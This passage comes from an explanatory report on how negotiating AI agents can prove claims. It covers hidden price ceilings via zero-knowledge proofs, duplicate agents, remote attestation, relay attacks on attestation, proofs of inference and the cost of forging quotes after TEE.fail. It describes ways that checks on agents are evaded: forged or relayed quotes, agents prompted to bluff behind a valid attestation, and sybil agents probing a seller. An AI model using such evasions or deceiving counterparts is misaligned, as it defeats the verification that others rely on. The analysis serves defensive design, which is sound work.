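The proof can work like the one for the bank balance, with the firm as issuer. The firm signs a Pedersen commitment to £50,000 together with the agent's public key, a description of the press and an expiry time. When the agent offers £46,000, it attaches a range proof that the hidden ceiling is at least that much. If the firm puts the ceiling in a BBS credential instead, the agent can avoid showing the same commitment to every dealer.

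AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit, each with its own rule for checking it, so they could add a hidden ceiling. But verifiers must reject any limit they don't recognise, so both sides would need software that supports the new one.

A firm whose server is always online doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs to keep its agent's price ceiling secret. The server can store the ceiling, check each offer against it, and sign a message such as "our agent may buy this press for £46,000", so the dealer sees only the approved price. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when the firm is offline, or when somebody outside the firm has to enforce the limit.

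Suppose the agent offers £44,000, then £46,000, then £48,000, each with a proof of authority. The dealer learns only that the ceiling is at least £48,000, which the last offer already implied. The agent gives away more if it answers the dealer's questions. The dealer could ask for proof of authority at £48,000, then at £50,000 or £46,000 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. If the ceiling is between £44,000 and £52,000, 13 such questions are enough to find it to the nearest pound, because a refusal is as informative as a proof. The agent should therefore prove its authority only for its current offer, as with proofs of funds, and refuse all requests about other prices.

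Even then, the agent can leak information about its ceiling. An agent that always closes half the gap to its ceiling might offer £40,000, £45,000 and £47,500, and a dealer who recognises the pattern can work out that the ceiling is £50,000. Timestamps can also reveal information. If the firm raises the ceiling during the negotiation, a new mandate dated minutes after the dealer asked for £49,000 suggests that the old ceiling was below that. AP2 mandates have an optional field for the creation time, which the agent would need to hide.

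### Lent credentials and duplicate agents

A company with a good record could lend its credential to a company without one, just as a friend could lend coins for a proof of reserves. Putting the same secret in all of a company's credentials discourages this, because sharing the secret to lend one credential lets the borrower use them all. Issuers can also lock the secret in a device. But neither measure stops a willing lender, who can keep the secret and the device and compute proofs for the borrower on request.

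Legal responsibility is a better deterrent to lending proofs. If a proof names the company that lent it as the buyer, the dealer can demand payment from that company. A company might sell proofs that it belongs to a trade association but would hesitate to sell the power to sign contracts in its name. Anonymous proofs of membership are therefore the easiest to lend.

One principal can also pose as several by using multiple agents. The printing firm could send ten seemingly unrelated agents to make different offers, see which offers the dealer takes seriously, and use what it learns in the real negotiation. The dealer could bid on its own press through a second account. Creating another agent costs almost nothing, so the number of bidders is a poor guide to the number of separate buyers unless someone limits duplicates.

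A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without revealing their name. Each issuer gives a person only one, but this limit depends on the issuer's checks, and someone who can use several issuers may get more than one. South and colleagues suggest combining these credentials with delegation so that websites meant for humans can admit agents that represent verified people.

A person with a single credential could still appear anonymously many times. To prevent this, the verifier can require a pseudonym that stays the same within one context. The verifier turns the context's name into a public number *w*. The holder computes *w*^*k*, where *k* is the secret in the credential, and proves that it used the right *k*. In the toy group with *k* = 5, a marketplace whose number is 3 always sees the pseudonym 13, and one whose number is 4 always sees 12. Each marketplace can notice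 when the same holder returns, but in a real group neither can connect the two pseudonyms.

For the press, the listing would be a sensible context. The dealer could then spot two offers from the same holder without learning what that holder has bought elsewhere. If the context were the whole marketplace, a troublesome buyer could not return under a new name, but each buyer's purchases would build up a profile. Pseudonyms can't stop the dealer's friend from placing a sham bid, because the friend is a different person. Companies are also harder to limit than people, since one person can own several companies. The marketplace could ask for the owner's personhood credential, though a large company has many owners and many employees who could lend their own credentials.

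### Anonymity and accountability

The firm has good reason to stay anonymous while it bargains, because a dealer who recognises a rich customer may raise the price. But if the firm breaks the contract, the dealer needs to know whom to sue. *Foundations of Anonymous Signatures* (Bobolz, Diaz and Kohlweiss, 2024) observes that in practice systems tend towards either full anonymity or full usefulness, although cryptography offers options in between.

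The firm's agent could encrypt the firm's name with an arbiter's public key and prove in zero knowledge that the encrypted name matches the one in its credential. The dealer cannot read the name, but the arbiter can reveal it in a dispute. The arbiter could also reveal it without good reason, so the two sides may prefer to split the decryption key among several arbiters who must act together.

Mandates that should work only once don't need an arbiter. A method from digital cash hides the principal's identity if the agent uses the mandate once and exposes it if the agent uses it twice. Suppose the identity is 7, and the agent hides it with a random number, 3, that belongs to the mandate. When a dealer sends the challenge 5, the agent answers 3 + 5 · 7 = 38, which is 5 in the toy group. This answer alone reveals nothing about the identity. If the agent uses the mandate again and gets the challenge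 2, it must answer 3 + 2 · 7 = 17, which is 6. Together, the two dealers can now calculate (5 − 6)/(5 − 2), which is the identity, 7, in the toy group. They can do this only after the second use, so the method punishes double spending but does not prevent it.

Storing evidence for disputes can reduce privacy. AP2's mandates and signed receipts show what the buyer approved and what each party saw, but whoever stores them also has a record of the buyer's purchases. South and colleagues raise a similar concern about identity providers, which could log where each agent goes. They note that credentials held by the user would reduce this tracking, though companies would have to rebuild functions that existing login systems provide, such as revocation.

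A firm buying a printing press can stay anonymous only until the dealer asks for a delivery address. It can bargain under a pseudonym and give its name when it signs, after the price is settled. A buyer of software or data might never have to give a name, so the seller would have to rely on an arbiter or on a deposit large enough to cover the loss from a broken promise.

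## Remote attestation of the negotiating program

A mandate proves whose agent made an offer, but not what software the agent runs. To stop its agent from buying two presses with one mandate, the firm can use a guard, a small program that holds the agent's signing key and signs only one purchase. But the guard runs on the firm's server, where the firm or an intruder could alter it or copy the key, so others can't verify the firm's claim that the guard exists. Remote attestation can provide evidence for that claim through a quote, a hardware-signed statement of which program a distant trusted execution environment (TEE) is running.

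### From a loaded program to a signed quote

1. The server's processor sets aside memory for the guard and encrypts it with keys that the server's main operating system and its operator cannot read.
2. As the guard loads, the processor computes a hash of it, called the measurement. If the software loads in several pieces, the processor hashes each new piece together with the previous result, so the final value depends on every piece and on their order.
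3. The dealer's agent sends a fresh random number. The guard creates a key pair inside the TEE and gives the processor a hash of the random number and its new public key.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the version of its own firmware and the hash from step 3. This is the quote.
5. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the manufacturer, so the dealer's agent needs to know only the manufacturer's root key in advance.
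6. The dealer's agent checks the signatures, the firmware version and its random number. It then compares the measurement with the value it expects for the guard.

If the firm changes a single byte of the guard, the measurement changes and the last check fails. The random number stops the firm from reusing an old quote.

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the main current systems for servers, protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's older SGX protects a single program, which leaves less code to examine. Large language models usually also need a graphics processor (GPU). NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts the link between the main processor and the GPU, and the GPU produces its own attestation report, so the dealer's agent has to check both the quote and this report.

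### The cost of running a language model in a TEE

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. The loss shrank as inputs grew longer and the GPU processed more of them together. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found larger losses in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. A model with 7 billion parameters produced 15.0% fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per second, and one with 30 billion produced 17.5% fewer. Users waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token. Wang and colleagues report the throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed.

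Much of the loss seems to come from software settings. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at a company called Confidential.ai, tested NVIDIA's newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They found a loss of 1–3% after tuning, compared with 30–40% for some standard configurations. In their tests, confidential mode didn't slow the GPU's calculations, but each command to the GPU had to cross an encrypted channel, which added about 12 microseconds. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. Recording the commands and sending them as one reduced the slowdown to 4%.

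These two 2026 studies used Intel hosts, so the figures for AMD hosts may differ. Asad and Grunseid also left out the time attestation takes. Still, an agent writes perhaps a few hundred tokens per offer, so even a 40% loss would add only seconds to a negotiation. The firm could instead run the language model on an ordinary machine and put only the guard, which needs no GPU, in a TEE. The quote would then cover the guard but not the model.

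### What a valid quote establishes

A valid quote is evidence only that a particular program was running on a particular kind of hardware at a particular time. A firm that runs the guard can send a message that a firm without it cannot, as long as nobody has broken the hardware. But a firm chooses its program, unlike its bank balance, and can install whatever the dealer wants to see. Attestation is therefore most useful for showing what a party's software will do from now on. If only the guard holds a certain key, the firm has committed itself to using that key only as the guard allows.

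The quote does not show that the program is honest. A program that states a limit of £46,000 whatever its instructions say can still get a valid quote. An honest program may also receive false inputs, such as a false balance that the firm typed in by hand.

If the program runs a language model, the dealer can predict little about its behaviour even from a complete description of it. The measurement can include a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so the dealer can know exactly which model is running. But nobody can tell from the weights how the model will act in every negotiation. Its behaviour also depends on its prompt, which the firm can supply after the measurement, so the firm could get a quote for a well-known model and then prompt it to bluff. The program could attest its prompt as well, but the firm might have written a false limit in it.

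The measurement describes the software as it loaded, so it does not change if an attacker later exploits a bug to take over the running program.

The firm also controls the power supply and the network. It can switch the guard off when talks go badly, so it can still stay silent. It can also start several copies of an attested program, give each a different input and pass on only the answer it likes. Restarting the guard could reset its count of purchases to zero, so the guard should create a new key each time it starts and keep that key only in protected memory. The firm's mandate then names the key of one running copy. The firm could still sign a second mandate for another copy, so the guard protects the dealer against a faulty or hijacked agent but not against a firm that intends to deceive.

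### Giving the hash a meaning

The dealer cannot tell what a program does from its measurement, which is a string of digits. If the firm says the string belongs to a guard that never signs twice, that claim is cheap talk again. The dealer needs the guard's source code and a way to compute the measurement from it.

Compiling the same source twice often produces two different files, because the tools record details such as the time or a folder name. A reproducible build holds these details and the tool versions constant, so anyone who builds the source gets the same file, byte for byte. The dealer, or an expert it trusts, can then read the source, build it, calculate the measurement and compare it with the quote. For a virtual machine, the build must also cover the operating system, since a doctored one could interfere with the guard inside the protected memory.

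Source code is of little use if the program can load other code later. A program that downloads and runs a script has the same measurement whichever script it downloads. It should therefore check any code it loads later against hashes in its own code, or have the processor add the loaded code to a measurement.

If the firm publishes its whole agent, the dealer could study its bargaining strategy. The firm may therefore prefer to publish only the guard and keep the strategy outside it. Alternatively, an auditor can read the code in private and sign the measurement, and the dealer then relies on the auditor as an issuer. Each update produces a new measurement, so somebody has to review every version.

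### Tying the quote to the connection

In a relay attack, a genuine quote describes a different machine from the one that presents it. Suppose an impostor runs an altered guard on an ordinary server and the real guard in a rented TEE. When the dealer's agent sends its random number, the ordinary server forwards it to the TEE and passes the quote back. The signatures are valid and the measurement is correct, but the dealer's agent is talking to the altered guard.

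The usual defence relies on the public key in the quote. The dealer's agent demands proof that the machine at the other end of the connection holds the matching private key, which should never leave the TEE. The defence fails if an attacker extracts that key.

CVE-2026-33697, a vulnerability made public in March 2026, is a flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI inside TEEs from Intel and AMD. According to OpenCVE's *CVE 2026 33697* (2026), Cocos AI sent its attestation evidence during the TLS handshake and tied it to a temporary key, but not to the connection as a whole. An attacker who extracted the key could use it for a relay attack. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and OpenCVE lists no known exploitation.

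Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that the problem goes beyond one product. They examined seven ways of tying evidence to the handshake using ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, and concluded that all seven are insecure. One reason is that the keys that will encrypt the conversation do not exist until the handshake is nearly over, so evidence sent earlier cannot contain anything derived from them.

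Attesting after the handshake avoids this difficulty. By then, both ends of the connection can use a TLS function called an exporter to derive the same value from their shared secrets, and the TEE can put that value in its quote. A relay involves two connections, one from the dealer's agent to the impostor and one from the impostor to the TEE. The two connections have different secrets, so the value in the quote does not match the one the dealer's agent calculates. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet standards body, also warns that evidence without this link remains open to relay attacks.

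In July 2026, Edgeless Systems responded by issuing a warning about its own attestation software, and the engineers behind one proposed IETF standard withdrew it. Sardar and colleagues want all developers to move attestation to after the handshake. The IETF has not endorsed their draft, and a competing draft keeps attestation in the handshake and adds a second round afterwards. Sardar and colleagues object that if the second round stops the attack, the first only adds complexity.

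For the press, the two agents should therefore connect before they attest. The quote should cover the dealer's random number, the exporter value and the public key with which the guard will sign offers. The firm's mandate has to name the same key, because a quote does not show who owns the machine that produced it. If the talks last days, the dealer's agent can ask for a fresh quote before it accepts the final offer.

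### Proofs that a model produced an output

Attestation makes the dealer depend on the chip maker. A verifier has to trust the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't require trust in any of these. The owner of a language model publishes a commitment to its weights and later proves that the committed model produced a given output from a given prompt.

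Such proofs are now much faster than Gopalakrishna's 15-minute example. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, which they tested on a 400-billion-parameter model. The model uses only about 17 billion parameters for each token, which keeps the proof manageable. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 when working through a large batch, or roughly 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens.

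The table compares FlashProve with smaller systems, including those in *Jolt Atlas* (2026) and Solberg's *Sable* (2026). *Sable* also gives the time for the system in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The figure for zkLLM, a 2024 system, comes from tests in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

| System | Model size (parameters) | Tokens | Time to prove | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
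| Jolt Atlas | 0.25 million | Not stated | 14 s | Laptop |
| zkGPT | Over 100 million | Not stated | About 22 s | CPU |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 1,024 | 33.6 s | GPU |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | One GPU |
| FlashProve | 400 billion (17 billion in use) | 1,024 | About 9 s, averaged over a batch | One H100 |

These times depend heavily on the test. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model of the same size as the one in the table, more than ten times the table's figure. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proving times of 104 to 526 seconds for only 16 tokens from three sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, using 32 processor threads.

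Proofs still take far more computation than attestation. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an output as to compute it, and FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software. Solberg estimates that a Sable proof covering 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so proving ten offers would take about 15 minutes and cost 64 cents, which a buyer of a £46,000 press could afford. The dealer's agent would have to download about 135 MiB for each offer and spend 19 seconds checking it. A FlashProve proof takes about as long to check but is only 18.8 MB.

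Accuracy may be a bigger obstacle. Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, and the firm has to run that version for the proof to match its offers. In Solberg's tests, this version and the original had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, which a negotiation with a few documents would soon exceed. According to Solberg, whose own system covers the whole reply, FlashProve's proof covers only one generated token by default.

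Song, an independent researcher, proposes to leave the model unchanged and check random samples of the computation. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. The check may be good enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it could miss a single altered digit, which is enough to change a price.

Privacy is another difficulty, because these systems mostly don't hide the prompt, which is the secret a bargainer needs to protect. FlashProve hides the model's weights, but the checker needs the prompt, and Sable is not zero-knowledge. The printing firm may not mind if the dealer knows which public model it uses, but it cannot show a prompt that contains its £50,000 limit. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle hide the prompt, and Song's design is meant to do so. A TEE can already keep the prompt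 from the dealer.

As with a measurement, the dealer has to know what the commitment stands for. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a proof ties an output to the committed weights, but not to the model's advertised size or the amount of work behind the output. If the model is public, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights, much as a reproducible build lets anyone recompute a measurement.

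A proof of inference also covers only the calculation, not the machine that performed it. The firm could run the model with twenty different prompts and send only the offer it likes best, with a valid proof. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a complete run of an agent. Proving a coding assistant's run took about 100 seconds and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds, but a firm could still choose which run to show. Such a proof cannot show that a signing key exists in only one place or that a program has deleted a file, so the guard needs hardware, as do agents that bargain inside a TEE.

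Proofs are better suited to later disputes. If the firm and the dealer argue a year later about which model wrote an offer, an arbiter can still check the proof. A quote from that day is weaker evidence because someone who has since extracted a chip's signing key could have forged and backdated it.

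## When attestation can be forged at a price

Anyone who extracts the key a processor uses to sign its quotes can produce a valid quote for a program that is not running in a TEE. In October 2025, researchers showed that extracting the key costs far less than many TEE users had assumed. A dealer who receives a quote now has to consider whether the other side could gain more from a forged quote than the forgery would cost.

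### Attestation keys for under $1,000

The attack, called TEE.fail, requires physical access to the server. In *Poster*, a short summary of their research, Chuang, Seto and colleagues say the equipment can be built for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with the highest trust status, "UpToDate", and could then sign quotes with any contents they chose. An employee of Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs, writes in the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that the attack takes about 15 minutes, and that one forged quote passed at the highest status despite containing nonsensical measurements.

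A stolen Intel key also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. Chuang and colleagues passed off a GPU report from a different computer as their own and ran GPU programs with no protection. So a dealer's agent could check both the quote and the GPU report and still be dealing with an unprotected machine. On AMD's newer servers, they extracted a signing key from software inside the TEE. The owner of a guard that is supposed to sign only one purchase could copy its key this way and sign a second.

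Two attacks published shortly before TEE.fail worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory, whereas TEE.fail works on DDR5, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. One of them, WireTap, also cost under $1,000 and took less than 45 minutes. The WireTap researchers used a forged quote to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that promises privacy, and received a secret that the network gives only to trusted machines. The other attack, Battering RAM, let an attacker read and change memory that Intel's SGX was meant to protect. The Battering RAM researchers thought rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, law enforcement or someone in the supply chain might carry out such an attack, SecurityWeek reports.

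When the researchers disclosed TEE.fail, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because a forged quote passes the same checks as a genuine one.

### The manufacturers' position

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the attack, repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix for the same reason. Intel also told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so these machines will stay vulnerable as long as they are in use. AMD has made an exception for at least one other physical attack. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a flaw it also considers out of scope.

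The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, because the provider keeps strangers away from the machines. It is less helpful in a negotiation where the printing firm runs the guard in its own office, because the firm then has physical access to the machine and the dealer wants to check the firm's honesty. Intel advises anyone who relies on a quote to understand how well the machine is physically protected, but the quote doesn't contain that information.

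### Evidence that costs money to fake

A party that is not running the promised program can still pay for a forged quote, so forgeable quotes fall somewhere between hard evidence and cheap talk. Kartik (2009) studies this middle ground in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. In his model, the sender wants to seem like a higher type than it is, but loses more the further its claim is from the truth. Most senders exaggerate, and the receiver adjusts for it. But claims have an upper limit, so the highest types all make the same claim and the receiver cannot tell them apart.

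Suppose a dealer can doctor a press's service records to make the press seem newer. Each year of remaining life adds £1,000 to the price, and adding *m* false years costs £100 × *m*². At five false years, the marginal cost reaches about £1,000 a year, so dealers with fairly new presses exaggerate by almost five years. Buyers subtract those years and pay roughly the right price. Each of these dealers still spends up to £2,500 on doctoring records, because buyers would discount an honest record too and assume the press was about five years older than it is.

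Someone with a stolen key can sign an attestation quote for any program, so the cost of forging a quote doesn't depend on the size of the lie. A simpler model with a fixed cost of forgery therefore fits better.

Suppose agents sell runs of a language model on confidential documents. A run is worth $100 to the buyer if a TEE protects the documents and $40 if it does not. Half of the sellers have a TEE and can send a genuine quote for free. The others can forge a quote at a cost of *F*. Buyers pay what they expect a run to be worth, so a seller without a quote gets $40.

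If buyers believed every quote, they would pay $100, and a forger would gain $60 before costs. When the forging cost *F* is above $60, nobody forges, and the quote works as hard evidence. When *F* is $50, some sellers forge, but each forgery lowers the price buyers will pay. If five of ten sellers have a TEE and one of the other five forges a quote, buyers see six quotes worth $540 in total and pay $90 each. The forger keeps $40 after the $50 cost, the same as a seller that admits it has no TEE, so nobody else has a reason to forge.

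| Cost of forging, *F* | Sellers without a TEE who forge | Price with a quote | Share of quotes that are forged | Average spent on forging per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $60 | None | $100 | None | $0 |
| $50 | 1 in 5 | $90 | 1 in 6 | $5 |
| $40 | 1 in 2 | $80 | 1 in 3 | $10 |
| $30 | All | $70 | 1 in 2 | $15 |
| $10 | All | $70 | 1 in 2 | $5 |

When the price of forging a quote, *F*, is between $30 and $60, the share of sellers without a TEE who forge is 60/*F* − 1. Below $30, they all forge. Buyers then pay $70, the average value of a run, and can't use a quote to tell which sellers have a TEE.

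Buyers break even in every row because they expect some forgeries. In the first four rows, sellers without a TEE always end up with $40, so honest sellers bear the whole cost of forging through lower prices. Security improvements can make things worse if they are too small. Raising *F* from $10 to $30 triples the money wasted on forging, while the quote remains worthless.

In *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, Lacker and Weinberg (1989) study contracts where one party privately sees an outcome and can pay to disguise it. To remove the incentive to falsify, a contract must ensure that this party gains no more from a false report than the report costs to fake.

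In the example, that means paying no more than *F* extra for a quote. Suppose *F* is $20. Without a contract, every seller sends a quote and gets $70, and the forgers keep $50 after costs. If buyers agree to pay $80 with a quote and $60 without one, forging is no longer profitable. Every seller is $10 better off, and buyers still break even on average. But the buyers have to stick to the agreement. A rival could offer $90 to sellers with quotes, which would leave the original buyers overpaying for the rest and make forging profitable again.

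### One key, many quotes

The $1,000 pays for the equipment to steal a key, not for a single forged quote. A forger can use the same key until the manufacturer or the verifiers revoke it. If getting a key costs *K* and each use has a probability *d* of being caught, the key lasts for 1/*d* uses on average. The cost per forged quote is therefore

*F* = *K* ÷ (1/*d*) = *Kd*

With *K* = $1,000, the chance of catching each use has to reach 6% to keep *F* at $60.

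| Chance of catching each use | Average uses per key | *F* | Price with a quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | About 17 | $60 | $100 |
| 5% | 20 | $50 | $90 |
| 3% | About 33 | $30 | $70 |
| 1% | 100 | $10 | $70 |

If a key cost $170,000, catching one use in about 2,800 would be enough. The fall in equipment prices has therefore made detection much more important.

A forger who only wants to read secrets is likely to be hard to detect. The signature on a forged quote is valid, and a buyer whose documents leak may never find out or may be unable to trace the leak to a particular seller. Chuang and colleagues describe how an operator of BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, could exploit customers' trades undetected. A broken promise is easier to notice. If the printing firm copies its guard's key and buys two presses with money for one, the unpaid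 dealer will complain.

The formula also assumes that the forger has many deals to cheat on. In the example, a seller that expects to make only ten sales cannot spread the cost over 17, so it would lose money by forging even if nobody ever caught it. But a single deal can be enough if it is large. Cheating over a £46,000 press could easily bring in more than $1,000, so detection after the sale would come too late to make the forgery unprofitable.

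### What the $1,000 leaves out

The researchers' figure covers the attack equipment, but a forger also needs a suitable server and the skill to carry out the attack. If these add $10,000 to *K*, the required detection rate in the example falls from 6% to about 0.55%. Physical access is expensive for an outsider who has to bribe a technician, but a firm that owns the server already has it.

A forger also risks prosecution, lawsuits and the loss of future business. If being caught costs *L* on top of the lost key, the formula becomes *F* = *d*(*K* + *L*). With *K* at $1,000 and *L* at $20,000, a detection rate *d* of about 0.3% would keep *F* at $60. These risks deter an established printing firm more than an anonymous agent that can return under a new name.

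The formula also omits factors that make forging cheaper. The equipment still works after somebody revokes a key, so getting a second key may require little more than another processor and some time. The researchers have also published schematics for their device, as SecurityWeek notes, which reduces the work for anyone who wants to repeat the attack. And one skilled forger could sell quotes to many dishonest sellers, who wouldn't need to learn the technique. The true cost of a forged quote could therefore be well above or below $1,000 × *d*, and nobody has published a reliable estimate.

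### Certifying where a machine stands

An ordinary quote shows which program is running but not where. In 2026, several organisations worked on closing this gap, which Rezabek (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describes as a lack of evidence that a program runs inside a trusted data centre. Intel's solution, the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), works as follows:

1. When a cloud provider installs a server, the server generates an identity number.
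2. The provider signs a statement that the server with this number belongs to it.
3. The server's quotes include the number.
4. The verifier checks the provider's signature and compares the number in the statement with the one in the quote.

A forger with a key stolen from a server in a garage would fail the last check, because no cloud provider has vouched for that server. The forger would need a key from a machine inside the data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's sites, so reaching such a machine could cost far more than the equipment.

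*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July 2026 draft specification by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, reports that Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking these statements. Google already offers a similar check for its own servers. Its *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how a verifier can look up a server's identity in a public registry, which also gives the server's approximate location. Flashbots, a company that runs TEE-based services for Ethereum, has added Google's check to its verification software, though it would prefer POE because any hosting company could use it.

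A statement of ownership is only as reliable as the provider that signs it, and it can go out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that a dishonest data-centre operator could take an endorsed server off the premises and keep producing valid proofs until the statement expired or the operator updated its inventory. Intel's tool sets a default lifetime of five years, and the draft has no built-in way to revoke a single statement. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes.

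A dishonest host can also control a server that is in the right building. POE does not check the software that manages the virtual machines. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the design in *Proof of Cloud*, checks it with a second security chip, but Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach acknowledge that DCEA is harder to integrate. In 2026, researchers presented an attack called Fabricked. According to Tom's Hardware, it let a malicious cloud host read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports without physical access. Knowing the server's location would not have protected the customer. Manufacturers can patch many flaws of this kind, unlike the weakness behind TEE.fail.

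A firm that wants to keep the guard on its own premises could hire an auditor. *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements* (Richardson, 2025) proposes a way to record statements by people who have inspected a device in person. A group called Proof of Cloud, which shares its name with Rezabek's paper, already has human witnesses confirm that particular servers are under a provider's control. But inspecting every processor takes a lot of work, and the firm could start tampering as soon as the auditor leaves. Seals, cameras or surprise visits would make the inspection more useful.

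For the press, it would be simpler to run the guard at a cloud provider that neither side controls. The forum post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as arguing that a provider would be foolish to steal from its customers because a single whistleblower could destroy its business. This makes *L* in the formula very large. If being caught would cost a provider $1 billion, even a 0.01% chance of detection would put *F* at $100,000, more than the price of the press. The argument applies to a decision by the company itself, but a technician who takes a bribe has much less to lose.

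### Raising the cost and limiting the stakes

The dealer could ask for quotes from two machines with processors from different manufacturers. That would double the cost of forging if each machine needed a separate attack, but TEE.fail used the same setup on Intel and AMD servers, so the second machine might add little. It helps more if independent companies operate the two machines, because a forger would then need access to both sites.

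Using more machines makes results more trustworthy but secrets less safe. Suppose each machine has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. If two machines must agree on a result, the chance that an attacker controls both is 0.25%. If both hold the firm's price limit, the chance that at least one leaks it is 9.75%. Two machines are therefore better than one for checking that the guard signs only once, but worse for storing the price limit.

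Revocation limits how long a forger can use a stolen key, but someone first has to notice the theft. Verifiers can rely less on detection by accepting only a fixed number of quotes from each key. With a limit of 16, a forger who pays $1,000 for a key spends at least $62.50 per forged quote, even if the theft goes unnoticed. The verifiers would have to share a count of each key's quotes, and the limit works only if a replacement key costs as much as the first.

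Deposits make detection more costly for the forger. If a seller deposits $5,000 and loses it when caught, a forged quote costs *F* = *d*(1,000 + 5,000) on average, so a 1% detection rate is enough to reach $60. The agents then need someone to decide whether a quote was forged, which may be hard when the only evidence is a leaked document.

The dealer can also limit how much it could lose by believing a quote. The gain from a forgery should stay below *F*. Keys are reusable, so the limit on each deal has to account for other deals. A forger that earns $50 from each of 100 deals makes $5,000 from a $1,000 key. A marketplace could cap the total value of open deals that depend on one machine, but it would not see deals elsewhere that depend on the same machine. Losses from shared secrets are harder to cap, because a single break-in can expose everyone's data.

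If the guard runs in the printing firm's office, the dealer should not deliver a £46,000 press based on the guard's attestation quote alone. The dealer can rely on the quote to continue negotiating, since a forgery at that stage would waste only some time, and can ask for money in escrow before turning other buyers away.

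## Proving that nothing has been left out

Suppose the press dealer sends the printing firm's agent a service record that shows six routine services. The manufacturer's engineers signed every page, and every signature is genuine. The firm's agent still can't tell whether the dealer removed a page about a seventh visit to repair a cracked frame, because checking the signatures would expose a forged page but not a missing one.

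Signatures, zero-knowledge proofs and attestation make it hard to pass off false statements as true. Showing that nothing has been left out requires a proof of completeness. The firm lacked such a proof when it wanted to show that it had at most £46,000.

### Why absence is harder to prove

The dealer can show one signed page to prove that an engineer visited, but to prove that no other engineer did, it would have to rule out every other page that might exist, including pages from engineers the firm has never heard of. Under normality, an agent can combine all its documents into one proof, but it still can't prove that it has included them all.

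Jiang gives the example of new hedge funds, which trade with their own money for a trial period before they accept outside investors. Investors don't know when the trial began, so a manager can leave out a bad start and show only the accurate later returns. Even a long record may be incomplete. In Jiang's model, managers sometimes show poor early returns anyway. If every manager with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that some of these managers would do better to show theirs. Managers also prefer to show the longer of two records that look equally good, because a fund with a short history cannot produce a long one.

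Numbering the entries solves part of the problem. Suppose a controller built into the press signs each service entry, numbers it from 1 and adds the hash of the previous entry. The dealer cannot remove entries from the start or middle of the record without leaving a visible gap. It could still leave off the latest entries, so the firm's agent sends a random number and asks the controller to sign a new entry that contains it. The firm can then check that it has everything the controller recorded, but the record could still omit work done without the controller, such as a weld to the frame.

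### Absence from a fixed list

It is much easier to prove that an item is absent from a list once somebody has fixed the list. Suppose a registry lists the serial numbers of machines that lenders have a claim on, and the numbers are 12, 19, 31 and 40. A dealer wants to prove that its press, number 25, is not on the list.

The registry can publish a single hash for the whole list by building a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle:

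1. It sorts the numbers and hashes each one. These four hashes are the leaves of the tree.
2. It hashes the leaves for 12 and 19 together, and does the same for 31 and 40.
3. It hashes the two results together to get the root, which it signs and publishes.

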